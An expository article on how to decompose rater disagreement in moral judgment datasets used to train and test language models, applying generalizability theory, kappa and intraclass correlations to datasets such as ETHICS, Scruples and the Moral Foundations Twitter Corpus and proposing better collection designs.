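# Decomposing disagreement in moral judgment datasets used to train and evaluate AI

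## Moral judgment datasets and why one agreement figure is not enough

A moral judgment dataset contains short descriptions of acts or situations, called scenarios, and people's judgments of them. An entry might pair "keeping the extra change a cashier handed over by mistake" with the verdict "wrong". The people who judge the scenarios are called raters, or "annotators" in most machine-learning papers.

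Developers use these datasets to train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots. In training, they adjust a model until its answers match the human labels; this is called fine-tuning when the model has already learned from general text. In testing, they withhold the labels and count how often the model's answers match them. The same dataset often serves both purposes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) fine-tuned models on human labels from two of the datasets described below. They also used human labels as the answer key for every method they compared, including one in which a model generates its own training labels.

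Raters often give different answers to the same moral question, but an answer key records only one. One rater may be strict about everything. Another may have a firm view about lying in particular, have read the sentence differently, have grown up with different customs, or have been tired. Dataset papers usually report a single agreement figure, which shows how much raters disagree but not why.

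### The datasets

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 English-language examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral intuition. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote most of the scenarios, and other workers relabeled them. The team discarded examples with low agreement and collected about 1,000 contentious ones as a separate set.

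The longer ETHICS scenarios come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with a short code that blames the poster, the other person, everyone or no one, or asks for more information. Several research groups have collected these verdicts, which come from volunteers who choose which stories to answer.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 verdicts, a median of eight per anecdote. It keeps the full tally of verdicts for each anecdote, not just the most common verdict, because many anecdotes divided readers. A second part of the dataset contains 10,000 pairs of short actions taken from the anecdotes and records which action in each pair at least five Mechanical Turk workers found less ethical.

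The Commonsense Norm Bank is much larger, at about 1.7 million judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, assembled it from four earlier datasets to train and test Delphi, a model that predicts how people would judge everyday situations. Most of the judgments came from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. An early critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objected that the dataset mixes medical advice and religious rules with moral judgments. For example, Delphi answered that drinking soy milk is "bad" if you have a soy allergy.

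Raters for the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus instead marked which moral concerns a tweet expresses, whether or not they shared those concerns. In *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues had 13 trained undergraduates label 35,108 tweets, with at least three raters per tweet. The labels cover ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

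The Moral Machine, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, is a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should spare when a fatal crash is unavoidable. It gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, far wider coverage than any of the other collections.

These datasets overlap. The Norm Bank contains 21,000 ETHICS scenarios, and Delphi's mode for comparing two actions was trained on the Scruples pairs, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). ETHICS and Scruples also draw on the same Reddit forum. Good results on all three are therefore weaker evidence than good results on three independent tests.

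Anyone who uses the labels must also decide how to combine them, and different rules can give the same tweet different labels. Suppose two raters mark a tweet as "harm" and a third marks it as both "care" and "fairness". Hoover and colleagues counted a category as present when at least half the raters chose it, which leaves only harm. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) trained a classifier on the same corpus but used a looser rule. It merged harm with care, then counted a concern as present if any rater had marked it. Under that rule, the tweet would be labeled both care and fairness, although only one of the three raters marked fairness.

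### Percent agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. If two raters each sort 100 scenarios into "wrong" and "not wrong" and match on 80, their agreement is 80%. (The numbers here and in the next two examples are invented.)

Some of those matches would happen by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

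Chance agreement is the match rate to expect if each rater kept the same overall proportion of "wrong" answers but assigned them at random. If two raters match on 80 of 100 scenarios and each answers "wrong" half the time, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. If another pair also matches on 80 scenarios but each rater answers "wrong" only 15 times in 100, chance agreement rises to 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745 and kappa drops to 0.22, even though the two pairs disagreed equally often.

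The same effect appears in the Twitter Corpus. Most tweets express no given moral concern, so "absent" dominates, and Hoover and colleagues obtained low kappas throughout. They then computed a version of kappa adjusted for the rarity of positive cases and judged agreement on the same data "reasonably high". For a two-way label, this version sets chance agreement at one half and would give 0.60 to both of the invented pairs. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) measured agreement in the corpus with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can handle missing labels, and described it as low to moderate. A reader who sees only one of these descriptions will misjudge how settled the labels are.

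The usual statistic for ratings on a scale is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from differences between scenarios. Suppose one rater scores five scenarios 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another scores them 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. They never give the same number, so percent agreement is zero. The variance between scenarios is 2.5, and the constant one-point gap between the raters adds 0.5. One version of the intraclass correlation counts that gap as disagreement and equals 2.5/3.0 = 0.83. Another ignores constant gaps and equals 1.00. Papers do not always specify which version they used.

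### Two datasets with the same agreement

In the invented ratings below, four raters score four scenarios from 1 (entirely acceptable) to 7 (entirely wrong). Raters A and B always give the same score as each other, as do C and D.

| Scenario | First dataset: A and B | First dataset: C and D | Second dataset: A and B | Second dataset: C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a party without a goodbye | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
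| Telling a friend a comforting lie | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reporting a relative to the police | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Reading a partner's private messages | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Rater's average | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Each scenario receives the same four scores in both datasets. The comforting lie, for instance, gets two 2s and two 4s in each. The datasets therefore have the same average scores, the same percent agreement between pairs of raters (33%), and the same value for the version of kappa used with several raters (0.21). No statistic computed only from the tally of scores for each scenario can distinguish the two datasets.

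The disagreement nevertheless differs in kind between the two datasets. In the first, A and B rate every scenario two points more harshly than C and D do, so subtracting each rater's own average removes the disagreement. All four raters put the scenarios in the same order and differ only in severity. In the second, no rater is harsher overall, but A and B think reading a partner's messages is the worst act, while C and D think reporting a relative is. Correcting for severity would not remove that disagreement.

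The difference matters to anyone who trains a model on these labels. If the project had recruited only people like A and B, every average in the first dataset would have been one point higher, but the ranking of the scenarios would have stayed the same. In the second dataset, the ranking would have changed.

The intraclass correlation that leaves out constant gaps does differ between the datasets, at 1.00 for the first and 0.62 for the second. But careless answering could also produce 0.62, so someone would have to ask C and D again to learn whether they truly object to comforting lies.

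Real raters seem to differ both in severity and in how they respond to content. Ren and colleagues trained models to predict each rater's answers in the Twitter Corpus. A model with no information about the rater reached an average F1 score, a measure of accuracy suited to rare categories, of 62.6. Giving each rater a fixed lean toward or away from each answer, which is close to severity, raised the score to 66.8. Letting each rater respond to the tweet's content in their own way raised it to 72.8. These are prediction scores, not shares of variance, and the last model had far more parameters, so the size of each step is only suggestive. Even the fixed leans were not one general trait, since two raters who leaned the same way on care leaned in opposite directions on fairness.

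### Generalizability theory

Psychologists and educational researchers faced this problem long before moral judgment datasets were built for AI. Classical test theory, the older approach, treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error term. Generalizability theory divides that error by source, using methods from the analysis of variance. Its first comprehensive treatment was *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, 1972).

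*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan's tutorial for the National Council on Measurement in Education, illustrates the vocabulary with an example. An investigator wants to measure how well people write, so she has them respond to essay prompts, and raters score the essays. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, so the prompt and the rater are both facets. In a moral judgment dataset, the scenario takes the place of the person being measured, and the facets are the rater, the wording of the question and the occasion on which the rater answered.

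Facets can be crossed or nested. In a crossed design, every rater judges every scenario, as in the invented table above. In a nested design, each scenario has its own raters. Raters are also nested within countries, since each rater belongs to only one. Nesting makes some sources of disagreement impossible to separate. For example, if a Reddit story draws harsh verdicts from people who commented on nothing else in the collection, nobody can tell whether those people are harsh in general or only about this story. Many datasets fall between the two designs. Ren and colleagues mapped which raters in the Twitter Corpus had labeled the same tweets and found separate clusters of raters, with few or no tweets shared between clusters. A difference between clusters may therefore come from the people or from the tweets they happened to receive.

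The universe score of a scenario is the average judgment it would get over all the raters, wordings and occasions one wants to generalize to. It replaces the "true score" of classical test theory, and it depends on which raters, wordings and occasions one chooses to include. In Brennan's example, an investigator might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while a colleague would want high school teachers. Similarly, "American crowdworkers" and "adults worldwide" define different universes. A scenario may have a different universe score in each, and neither score shows what is actually right.

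A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the variance components, which are the amounts each source contributes to the variance of single scores. A decision study, or D study, uses these components to predict how reliable other designs would be. In Brennan's hypothetical example, the G study gives 0.25 for differences between people, 0.15 for people doing better on some prompts than on others, 0.04 for raters ranking people differently, and 0.12 for the remainder. With three prompts and two raters, averaging shrinks the last three components to 0.15/3, 0.04/2 and 0.12/6, which sum to 0.09. Reliability, the share of variance in the averaged scores that reflects universe scores, is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74.

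If the investigator will only ever use those same three prompts, differences between prompts no longer count as error and the figure rises to 0.88. This increase comes from narrowing the claim rather than improving the measurement, and she can no longer draw any conclusion about how people would write on other prompts.

### The model for one judgment

For a dataset in which raters judge scenarios, the simplest model of a single judgment is

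judgment = mean + scenario + rater + rater-by-scenario + noise

or, in symbols, with s for the scenario and r for the rater,

X_sr = μ + ν_s + ν_r + ν_sr + e

The mean, μ, is the average of all the ratings. The scenario term is how much better or worse people in general judge this scenario to be than the average scenario. The rater term is the rater's overall severity. The rater-by-scenario term is the rater's stable personal view of this scenario, meaning how far they differ from others on it after accounting for severity. Noise is whatever would change if the same rater answered again.

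Rater C's score for the comforting lie is the sum of the overall mean, a scenario term, a rater term and a remainder. In both invented datasets, the overall mean is 4 and the lie averages 3, so its scenario term is −1. In the first dataset, C's score is 2 = 4 − 1 − 1 + 0, where the second −1 is C's leniency. In the second, C's score is 4 = 4 − 1 + 0 + 1, where the final +1 is a personal view, noise, or some of each.

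Because the model treats the terms as uncorrelated, their variances add up:

σ²(X) = σ²_s + σ²_r + σ²_sr + σ²_e

Both versions of the intraclass correlation can be calculated from this sum. The first divides σ²_s by the whole sum, which counts severity as disagreement. The second leaves σ²_r out of the divisor so that severity doesn't count. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* gives both for averages over any number of conditions, as the index of dependability and the generalizability coefficient, respectively.

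When each rater judges each scenario only once, the last two components can't be separated, and the data contain only their total, σ²_sr + σ²_e. NCME's course materials call the general difficulty "the problem of one," which arises when a design includes only one condition of some facet, here one occasion, so the effects of that facet merge with others. Most moral judgment datasets have this problem. Their disagreement could come mostly from settled moral differences or mostly from people changing their minds from one day to the next, and the labels alone would look much the same.

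### From test scores to text annotation

Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, brought the theory to text annotation. They reanalyzed published agreement percentages for phonetic transcription, in which teams listen to recorded speech and write down its sounds. The percentages were broken down by four facets: the consonant, the level of detail (broad or narrow), the speech material, and the team.

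The level of transcription detail accounted for 34% of the variance, the consonant for 26%, and the team for 0.41%. Agreement averaged 89% for broad transcription and 64% for narrow. Bayerl and Paul recommended transcribing at the broad level, with practice on the difficult consonants. Someone who saw only the poor overall agreement might have sent the transcribers back for more training instead.

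They also concluded that individual quirks did not cause the unreliability, but their data cannot establish this. A small team component means that the four teams reached similar levels of agreement. People within each team could still have disagreed for idiosyncratic reasons, and the data would not show this because the percentages had already combined their answers. A similar study of moral labels needs the individual judgments, with an identifier for each rater.

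Bayerl and Paul presented the G study as a follow-up to kappa, not a replacement for it. Kappa gives a first idea of how much disagreement there is, and researchers can then use a G study to look for the reasons. A G study can show that consonants are a major source of disagreement but not which consonants, so Bayerl and Paul went back to the raw percentages to find out.

Bayerl and Paul analyzed agreement rates, so a large consonant component meant that some consonants were hard to transcribe. In a dataset of moral ratings, a large scenario component is desirable because it means that people in general judge some acts much worse than others, which is what the dataset is supposed to record. Moral labels also change how to respond when annotators differ systematically. Bayerl and Paul advise retraining them, which makes sense for transcription because there is a correct sound to identify.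 Hoover and colleagues trained their raters too, but did not push them toward consensus because they worried that this would suppress "the natural variability of moral sentiment". They encouraged raters to avoid shortcuts that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgment.

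## Deciding what the labels measure and designing the collection

A project should decide what its labels are for before it recruits raters. That purpose determines which differences between raters count as error, and whether to train raters to agree, average over their differences or preserve them. It also determines what to ask raters and how often to ask them.

### Measuring scenarios, raters or models

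Researchers can use the same labels to measure a scenario, a rater or a model. A developer who wants to know how wrong American adults consider a comforting lie is measuring the scenario. A psychologist who wants to know how strict each rater is measures the raters. A team that scores a chatbot's verdicts against the human labels is measuring the model.

*Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2022) calls the things a researcher wants to tell apart "facets of differentiation" and the sources of nuisance variation "facets of generalization". The researcher assigns these roles, and changing them changes what each variance component means.

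| Source of variation | Scoring scenarios for a population | Describing the raters | Testing a model against the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario differences | Signal | Background, if all raters judge the same scenarios | The pattern the model should reproduce |
| Rater severity | Error, unless only the ranking matters and all raters judge all scenarios | Signal | Error in the answer key |
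| Stable personal view | Error | Signal in a profile of each rater's views, error in a measure of general strictness | Error in the answer key, unless the model should predict individuals |
| Country-by-scenario differences | Error if the countries are a sample of the world, signal if each country gets its own score | Signal | Depends on which population the test names |
| Occasion noise | Error | Error | Error in the answer key |

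A dataset's reliability means little until someone specifies what the dataset is measuring, because the same judgments can be more reliable for one purpose than for another. Suppose ten raters each judge the same ten scenarios once, and the variance components are 1.0 for scenarios, 0.4 for raters' general severity, 0.6 for their stable personal views of particular scenarios, and 0.5 for noise. For ranking the scenarios, the error variance is (0.6 + 0.5)/10 = 0.11, so reliability is 1.0/1.11 = 0.90. For ranking the raters by severity, the error variance is also 0.11, but the signal variance is only 0.4, so reliability is 0.4/0.51 = 0.78. For estimating one rater's view of one scenario, apart from their general severity, there is only one judgment to use, so reliability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55.

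Testing models adds another source of error, the choice of scenarios. One model may do better than another on stories about family and worse on stories about money, so a different sample of scenarios could reverse their order. Reducing this error requires more scenarios, because more raters would only make the answer key more accurate.

### Fixed and random facets

A facet is random if the conditions in the study represent a larger set, and fixed if they are the only conditions of interest. For example, country is fixed if a company will operate only in the United States, India and Japan, but random if the company recruits in those three countries to learn about people everywhere.

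Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, illustrate the difference with 419 texts by Norwegian schoolchildren, which two raters scored on eight scales such as spelling and organization. Some children spell well but organize badly. This unevenness is error if the eight scales are a sample of possible scales, because other scales would have favored other children, but it becomes part of the score if the assessment is only about those eight.

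The same reasoning applies to countries. When country is fixed, the variance of the universe scores is

σ²(universe) = σ²_s + σ²_sc / n_c

where σ²_sc is the country-by-scenario component and n_c is the number of countries. When country is random, the universe variance is only σ²_s, and σ²_sc/n_c counts as error. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that σ²_s is 1.0, σ²_sc is 0.3, there are three countries, and all other error in ranking the scenarios comes to 0.1. With country fixed, reliability is 1.1/1.2 = 0.92. With country random, it is 1.0/1.2 = 0.83. A paper that reports 0.92 and then describes its labels as "human moral judgments" has calculated one thing and claimed another.

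One test of whether a study's conditions are fixed or a sample is whether any repetition of the study would have to use the same ones. The answer can depend on how broad the claim is. Huebner and colleagues point out that a set of writing scales might be fixed for a study of native-language teaching but a sample for a study of writing in general. Likewise, the ten categories of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus are fixed for someone testing Moral Foundations Theory but a sample for someone studying moral language in general.

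Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed. This seems right for nearly all moral datasets, since developers don't build chatbots to satisfy a particular group of crowdworkers. An ethics committee whose rulings bind a hospital's staff might be an exception, but the committee would have to judge the same cases more than once, because the formulas for fixed raters require an estimate of personal views separate from noise.

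Scenarios, wordings and occasions are usually random too, because a developer wants a model to handle situations outside the dataset, however a user phrases them and whenever the user asks.

### Asking for raters' own views or for a given standard

The question raters are asked affects how much they differ and what their differences mean. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) describe two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply written guidelines, whether or not they agree with them. A researcher studying what people think needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

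They compared the approaches in an experiment on hate speech. Sixty raters, in three random groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group had to say whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another received detailed guidelines and had to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question but received only a short definition.

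| Instruction | Agreement between raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Only the detailed guidelines made a difference, and it was a large one. Raters in the "own view" and "short definition" groups tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that people given only a definition rely on their own opinions. If raters for a moral dataset get only a sentence or two about what "wrong" means, their labels therefore probably reflect their own views, even if the designers meant to measure something else.

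Guidelines should shrink both the severity component and the personal-view component, because they are meant to give every rater the same threshold and the same reasons. Röttger and colleagues reported only overall agreement, so their results do not show which component shrank more. But they released the labels, and all 20 raters in each group labeled all 200 posts, so a reanalysis could separate severity from the rest. It could not separate personal views from noise, because each rater labeled each post only once.

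When raters are applying guidelines, disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear, and the project should fix whichever it is. If raters are instead giving their own views, a low kappa partly reflects how divisive the topic is, but it doesn't show whether the raters did their job well.

When raters follow guidelines, high agreement, such as a kappa of 0.78, means that they understood the policy in much the same way. It provides no evidence that they or anyone else think the policy is right, because the universe score is now what the policy implies about a post rather than what people think of it.

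Guidelines are also easier to write for hate speech than for everyday morality. A platform can write rules for hateful posts, though Röttger and colleagues note that no guidelines cover every case. Guidelines that settled whether someone should lend money to an unreliable brother would amount to a moral theory, and someone would have to choose that theory. The descriptive approach has a different drawback, because capturing the spread of opinion on a single entry takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of toxic language that recruited 641 raters but could cover only 15 examples.

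Some datasets use neither approach. In the part of ETHICS about well-being, Hendrycks and colleagues had workers rank scenarios by how pleasant a typical person from the United States would find them. In the part about justice, workers counted an explanation as reasonable if they could easily imagine an everyday reasonable person giving it. Both tasks require workers to predict others' reactions, so two workers could give the same answer despite having opposite opinions, or different answers only because they have different ideas of what Americans are like. The personal-view component of such labels would mix moral differences with beliefs about other people, and no later analysis could separate them. Researchers who want both kinds of information can ask for workers' own views and their predictions in separate blocks.

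### What each design feature separates

Once the question is settled, the design determines which variance components anyone can estimate. Adding raters cannot make up for a missing feature.

| Feature of the collection | What it makes estimable | What stays mixed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater judges many scenarios that others also judge | Rater severity | Severity, personal views and noise |
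| The same rater judges the same scenario again after a delay | Stable personal views and occasion noise, separately | Personal views and noise |
| Each scenario appears in several wordings | Scenario-by-wording differences | The effect of the one wording and the effect of the scenario |
| Several raters from each of several countries judge the same scenarios | Country-by-scenario differences | Country and person, or country and scenario |

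**Overlapping raters.** When every scenario has its own raters, the analysis can estimate only the combined variance from severity, personal views and noise, written σ²_r:s (the colon means "nested within"). It can estimate severity separately only when each rater judges several scenarios that other raters have also judged.

**Several wordings.** A dataset with one wording per scenario has the "problem of one" again, and its reliability figures look better than they should. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, shows why for a writing test with only one essay prompt, which cannot distinguish a good writer from someone whom the prompt happened to suit. In a moral dataset, the wording takes the place of the prompt. With n raters, the usual calculation gives

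(σ²_s + σ²_sw) / (σ²_s + σ²_sw + σ²_rest / n)

where σ²_sw is the scenario-by-wording component and σ²_rest covers personal views and noise. Anyone who wants to generalize over wordings needs the same expression with only σ²_s on top.

Suppose σ²_s is 0.50, σ²_sw is 0.15 and σ²_rest is 0.60 (again invented). With six raters, the usual calculation gives 0.65/0.75 = 0.87, but the correct figure is 0.50/0.75 = 0.67. With 60 raters, the usual figure rises to 0.98 and the correct one only to 0.76, because adding raters mostly gives a more precise measure of how people react to one particular sentence.

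Repeating the study doesn't help if each repetition also uses a single wording. Brennan describes testing organizations that cite high correlations between raters from many separate analyses, each with a different single prompt. Those correlations are all inflated in the same way, so their average is too. A side study with at least two wordings of each scenario does help, even if it is much smaller than the main collection. The same problem arises with a single rater, such as the automated essay scorer in Brennan's example or a language model that produces all of a project's labels.

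"Wording" can refer to the question or to the description of the scenario. Every scenario can appear with every version of the question, such as "How wrong is this?" or "Is this acceptable?". But each scenario has its own set of paraphrases, so paraphrases are nested within scenarios, and the analysis cannot separate a general effect of longer sentences, for example, from an effect specific to one story. It can still estimate how much a scenario's score depends on the phrasing of its description.

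**Raters within countries.** A difference between one Indian and one American rater could be a difference between the countries or between two people. With many raters in each country, researchers can compare the difference between the country averages with the spread within each country. If a dataset mixes nationalities but does not record them, country differences end up in the rater components. If it recruits in only one country, that country's influence on the judgments ends up in the scenario component, because all the raters share it. Japanese raters normally read a Japanese translation, so a country difference may be partly a difference in wording. Using two independent translations would give some idea of how large that part is.

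### Repeating judgments after a delay

Language researchers almost never collect the repeat judgments needed to separate lasting views from noise. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics, which then listed more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with their own earlier judgments. More than half of these were about machine translation, and one was about abusive language. Many papers in the archive use no raters, so the rate among labeling studies must be higher than 56 in 80,000, but it is still very low.

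Abercrombie and colleagues then ran a small test using four language tasks. They took 50 items from each task that earlier raters had disagreed on, and had the same people label them twice, two weeks apart. Of the 30 people who started, 16 completed everything.

| Task | Agreement with other raters | Agreement with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
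| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

When labeling offensive language, two raters gave different answers on 31.7% of items, and a single rater asked twice gave different answers on 25.6%. The two rates are close, so someone who saw only the first would probably attribute too much of the disagreement to a clash of values. The items were deliberately more divisive than usual and none of the tasks asked for a moral judgment, so these percentages can't be generalized to moral datasets, but they do show that researchers shouldn't assume raters are consistent.

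Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped that repeats would explain why raters disagree. They expected an item to be subjective if raters differed from each other but kept to their own answers, and ambiguous or difficult if raters also contradicted themselves. To test this, two researchers labeled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they often disagreed with each other, and their final labels did not predict the pattern of agreement. Repeats can therefore separate stable from unstable disagreement, but the reason for the instability remains unknown. To learn whether a sentence is ambiguous, a project would do better to ask raters what they took it to mean.

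Most of the papers in the review repeated items within the same session, when raters may remember their answers, and 15 of the 56 did not make the interval clear. Two earlier studies that compared intervals, one over minutes to days and the other over one week to a month, found that self-agreement fell as the gap grew, so no single interval is correct. A two-week delay makes it harder to answer from memory and leaves limited time for real changes of mind. Whatever the delay, the noise component reflects only change over that period.

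### How large a G study should be

Psychologists who study judgments of beauty simulated 356,400 datasets to test how many raters and items are needed to estimate these components well. In each dataset, 20 to 100 raters scored 10 to 60 items twice. The datasets also varied in how much raters agreed with each other and with themselves. In general, about 60 raters and 30 items gave reasonable precision, and adding more brought smaller gains.

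Adding raters did more to improve the estimates of severity and personal views, while adding items did more to improve the estimate of differences between items. Ten items were too few, because even with 100 raters the estimate of people's self-consistency was only about as precise as it was with 20 raters and 20 items.

The same researchers recommend more than two rounds of judgments, based on real ratings rather than the simulations. Students rated the beauty of 66 faces or 66 unfamiliar objects ten times each. For faces, an index of how much taste is shared ranged from 0.39 to 0.62 depending on which two of the ten rounds were used, so the same students could appear to have mostly private or mostly shared taste. The estimates stabilized after about six rounds.

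These figures are a starting point for moral judgments, not a standard. The simulated raters agreed with one another to roughly the same degree, whereas moral opinion may divide into camps, like raters A and B against C and D in the invented example. The simulations did not include differences in wording or country, and every rater scored every item. The ten real rounds had only short breaks between them, so they provide little evidence about changes from week to week. Moral stories also take longer to read than faces do to view, and a person who reads the same story six times may start answering from habit.

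Still, the required collection is small. Sixty raters who each judge 30 scenarios three times produce 5,400 judgments, compared with the 130,000 examples in ETHICS. These numbers concern only how precisely one can estimate the components. One then uses those estimates to calculate separately how many raters each scenario needs.

### Partly overlapping designs

Large collections can use a partly overlapping design, in which raters judge different but intersecting sets of scenarios. They can't be fully crossed, because no rater can judge 10,000 scenarios, but they don't have to be fully nested.

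ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025), in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, give an example with 600 videos of children playing. A pilot study uses 60 of them. Each of six raters watches 20 videos chosen at random, arranged so that every video has two raters. This takes 120 ratings instead of the 360 that full crossing would need, yet severity can still be separated from the rest, because each rater shares videos with others. The components from the pilot then show whether one rater per video would be enough for all 600.

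The gaps in such a design don't bias the estimates because the researcher creates them at random. On a Reddit forum, readers choose which stories to answer, and someone may skip the stories they would have judged differently. The table of who judged what might have just as many gaps in both cases, but the usual estimates require further assumptions when readers choose the stories.

When scenarios share only some of their raters, differences in rater severity can distort even the ranking of scenarios, because one scenario may happen to get two strict raters and another two lenient ones. Part of the severity component then counts as error, and that part grows as scenarios share fewer raters.

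Other fields have worked with such data for years. *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research* (2008) says that workplace ratings often use designs that are neither crossed nor nested, shows how these designs can make the usual reliability statistics misleading, and proposes a replacement. In *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*, Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020) had the same problem with British school examinations, where different pairs of examiners mark different candidates' answers. They solved it by analyzing one exam question at a time.

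The overlap between raters' assignments has to connect the whole group. In the Twitter Corpus, Ren and colleagues found that each rater had labeled about a seventh of the tweets on average, yet the raters still fell into the separate clusters described earlier. The simplest way to prevent this is to have everyone judge a small set of the same scenarios, mixed in with each rater's random share.

A project could combine all this in two stages. Suppose it has 10,000 scenarios and is concerned with three countries. In the first stage, it draws 30 scenarios at random and recruits 60 raters in each country. Each rater judges all 30, half with one version of the question and half with another. Two weeks later, they judge all 30 again, with the same version for half of the scenarios and the other version for the rest. The rate at which answers change when the version stays the same measures noise,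 and any additional change when the version switches is due to wording. This stage takes 10,800 judgments and covers every row of the design table above, though a third session would make the estimates steadier. Three countries are enough if only those three matter, but they would give a very rough estimate of how much countries vary worldwide. In the second stage, overlapping groups of raters label the other 9,970 scenarios, and the project uses the first-stage results to choose the number of raters.

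### What existing datasets allow

Few existing collections have these features. The table covers three for which the relevant details are documented.

| | ETHICS | Scruples anecdotes | Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | One final label per scenario | Tally of verdicts per story | Yes |
| Rater identities | Not with the labels | Not in the tally | Yes |
| Overlap | Several raters per example, untraceable | Untraceable from the tally | Three to eight raters per tweet, in separate clusters |
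| Planned repeats | None described | None | None described |
| Wordings per scenario | One | One | One |
| Countries | United States, Canada and Britain, plus one relabeling in India | Not in the tally | No comparison between countries |
| What can be separated | No rater components | Total disagreement on each story | Severity, within clusters |

The Twitter Corpus is the most useful of the three for a G study because it identifies its raters. The reported number of raters differs, though, with Ren and colleagues counting 23 and Hoover and colleagues describing 13. Researchers also can't use any of the three to separate lasting moral differences from noise.

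Two other collections from the previous section have different limits. The Commonsense Norm Bank lacks rater information that one of its source datasets had already dropped. The Moral Machine has wide coverage, but its raters chose to visit the website, so a difference between two countries may come partly from who in each country found it.

A new dataset can avoid most of these problems with almost no extra work. Each judgment needs its own row with a code for the rater, the exact question and scenario text, the date, and the rater's country and language. Codes are enough, so raters can stay anonymous.

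### Filtering by agreement

Many projects also remove the scenarios on which raters disagree. The ETHICS team did so deliberately, because it wanted clear-cut examples and not moral dilemmas. Hendrycks and colleagues list the rules:

| Part of ETHICS | Rule for keeping an example |
|---|---|
| Justice, duties, short everyday scenarios | At least 4 of 5 raters agree |
| Virtues | All 3 raters agree |
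| Well-being | A majority of 7 raters confirm the whole ranking |
| Long Reddit stories | At least 100 votes, at least 95% of them for the same verdict |

The selection began earlier, when the writers of the short everyday scenarios had to produce one clearly wrong act and one that was not clearly wrong. The project also avoided topics such as mercy killing. For the Reddit stories, the team counted the upvotes on each comment that gave a verdict, so many "votes" came from readers who approved of someone else's judgment rather than writing their own.

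The separate set of about 1,000 contentious stories also leaves out ordinary disagreement, where most people lean one way and a sizeable minority leans the other. It contains stories on which 40% to 60% of the votes went each way, and the team published it without verdicts. A story on which 75% of voters blamed the poster, for example, is in neither set.

Filtering raises apparent agreement in two ways, which an invented example can separate. Suppose half the scenarios in a pool are clear, with 95% of people giving the same answer to each, and half are contested, with 70% giving the same answer. Two people chosen at random would agree on 74% of the pool. If five raters judge each scenario and the project keeps only the scenarios on which at least four agree, it keeps 98% of the clear ones and 56% of the contested ones.

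Among the scenarios that remain, the five raters agree with each other 85% of the time, but a fresh panel judging the same scenarios would agree only 79% of the time. The rise from 74% to 79% comes from removing contested scenarios. The further rise to 85% occurs only because the filter was more likely to keep contested scenarios whose five raters happened to agree. About one in 18 of the contested scenarios that passed would be labeled with the minority's answer.

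The filter removes the scenarios on which personal views differ most, so the variance component for those differences shrinks. Clearly good and clearly bad acts remain, so differences between scenarios make up a larger share of the remaining variance. A G study of the filtered data would describe that data correctly, but it would badly mislead anyone who applied it to moral judgments in general. Releasing the individual labels for the surviving scenarios would not fix this, because the missing variance was in the scenarios that were removed.

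Later comparisons have the same bias. Hendrycks and colleagues had ten raters in India relabel each short everyday scenario in the test set, and the majority answer matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. They suspected that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches, which would make real cultural disagreement even rarer. But the test set included only scenarios that other raters had already agreed on, and majority votes hide minority views within each country. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much Indian and American raters would differ on an unfiltered set.

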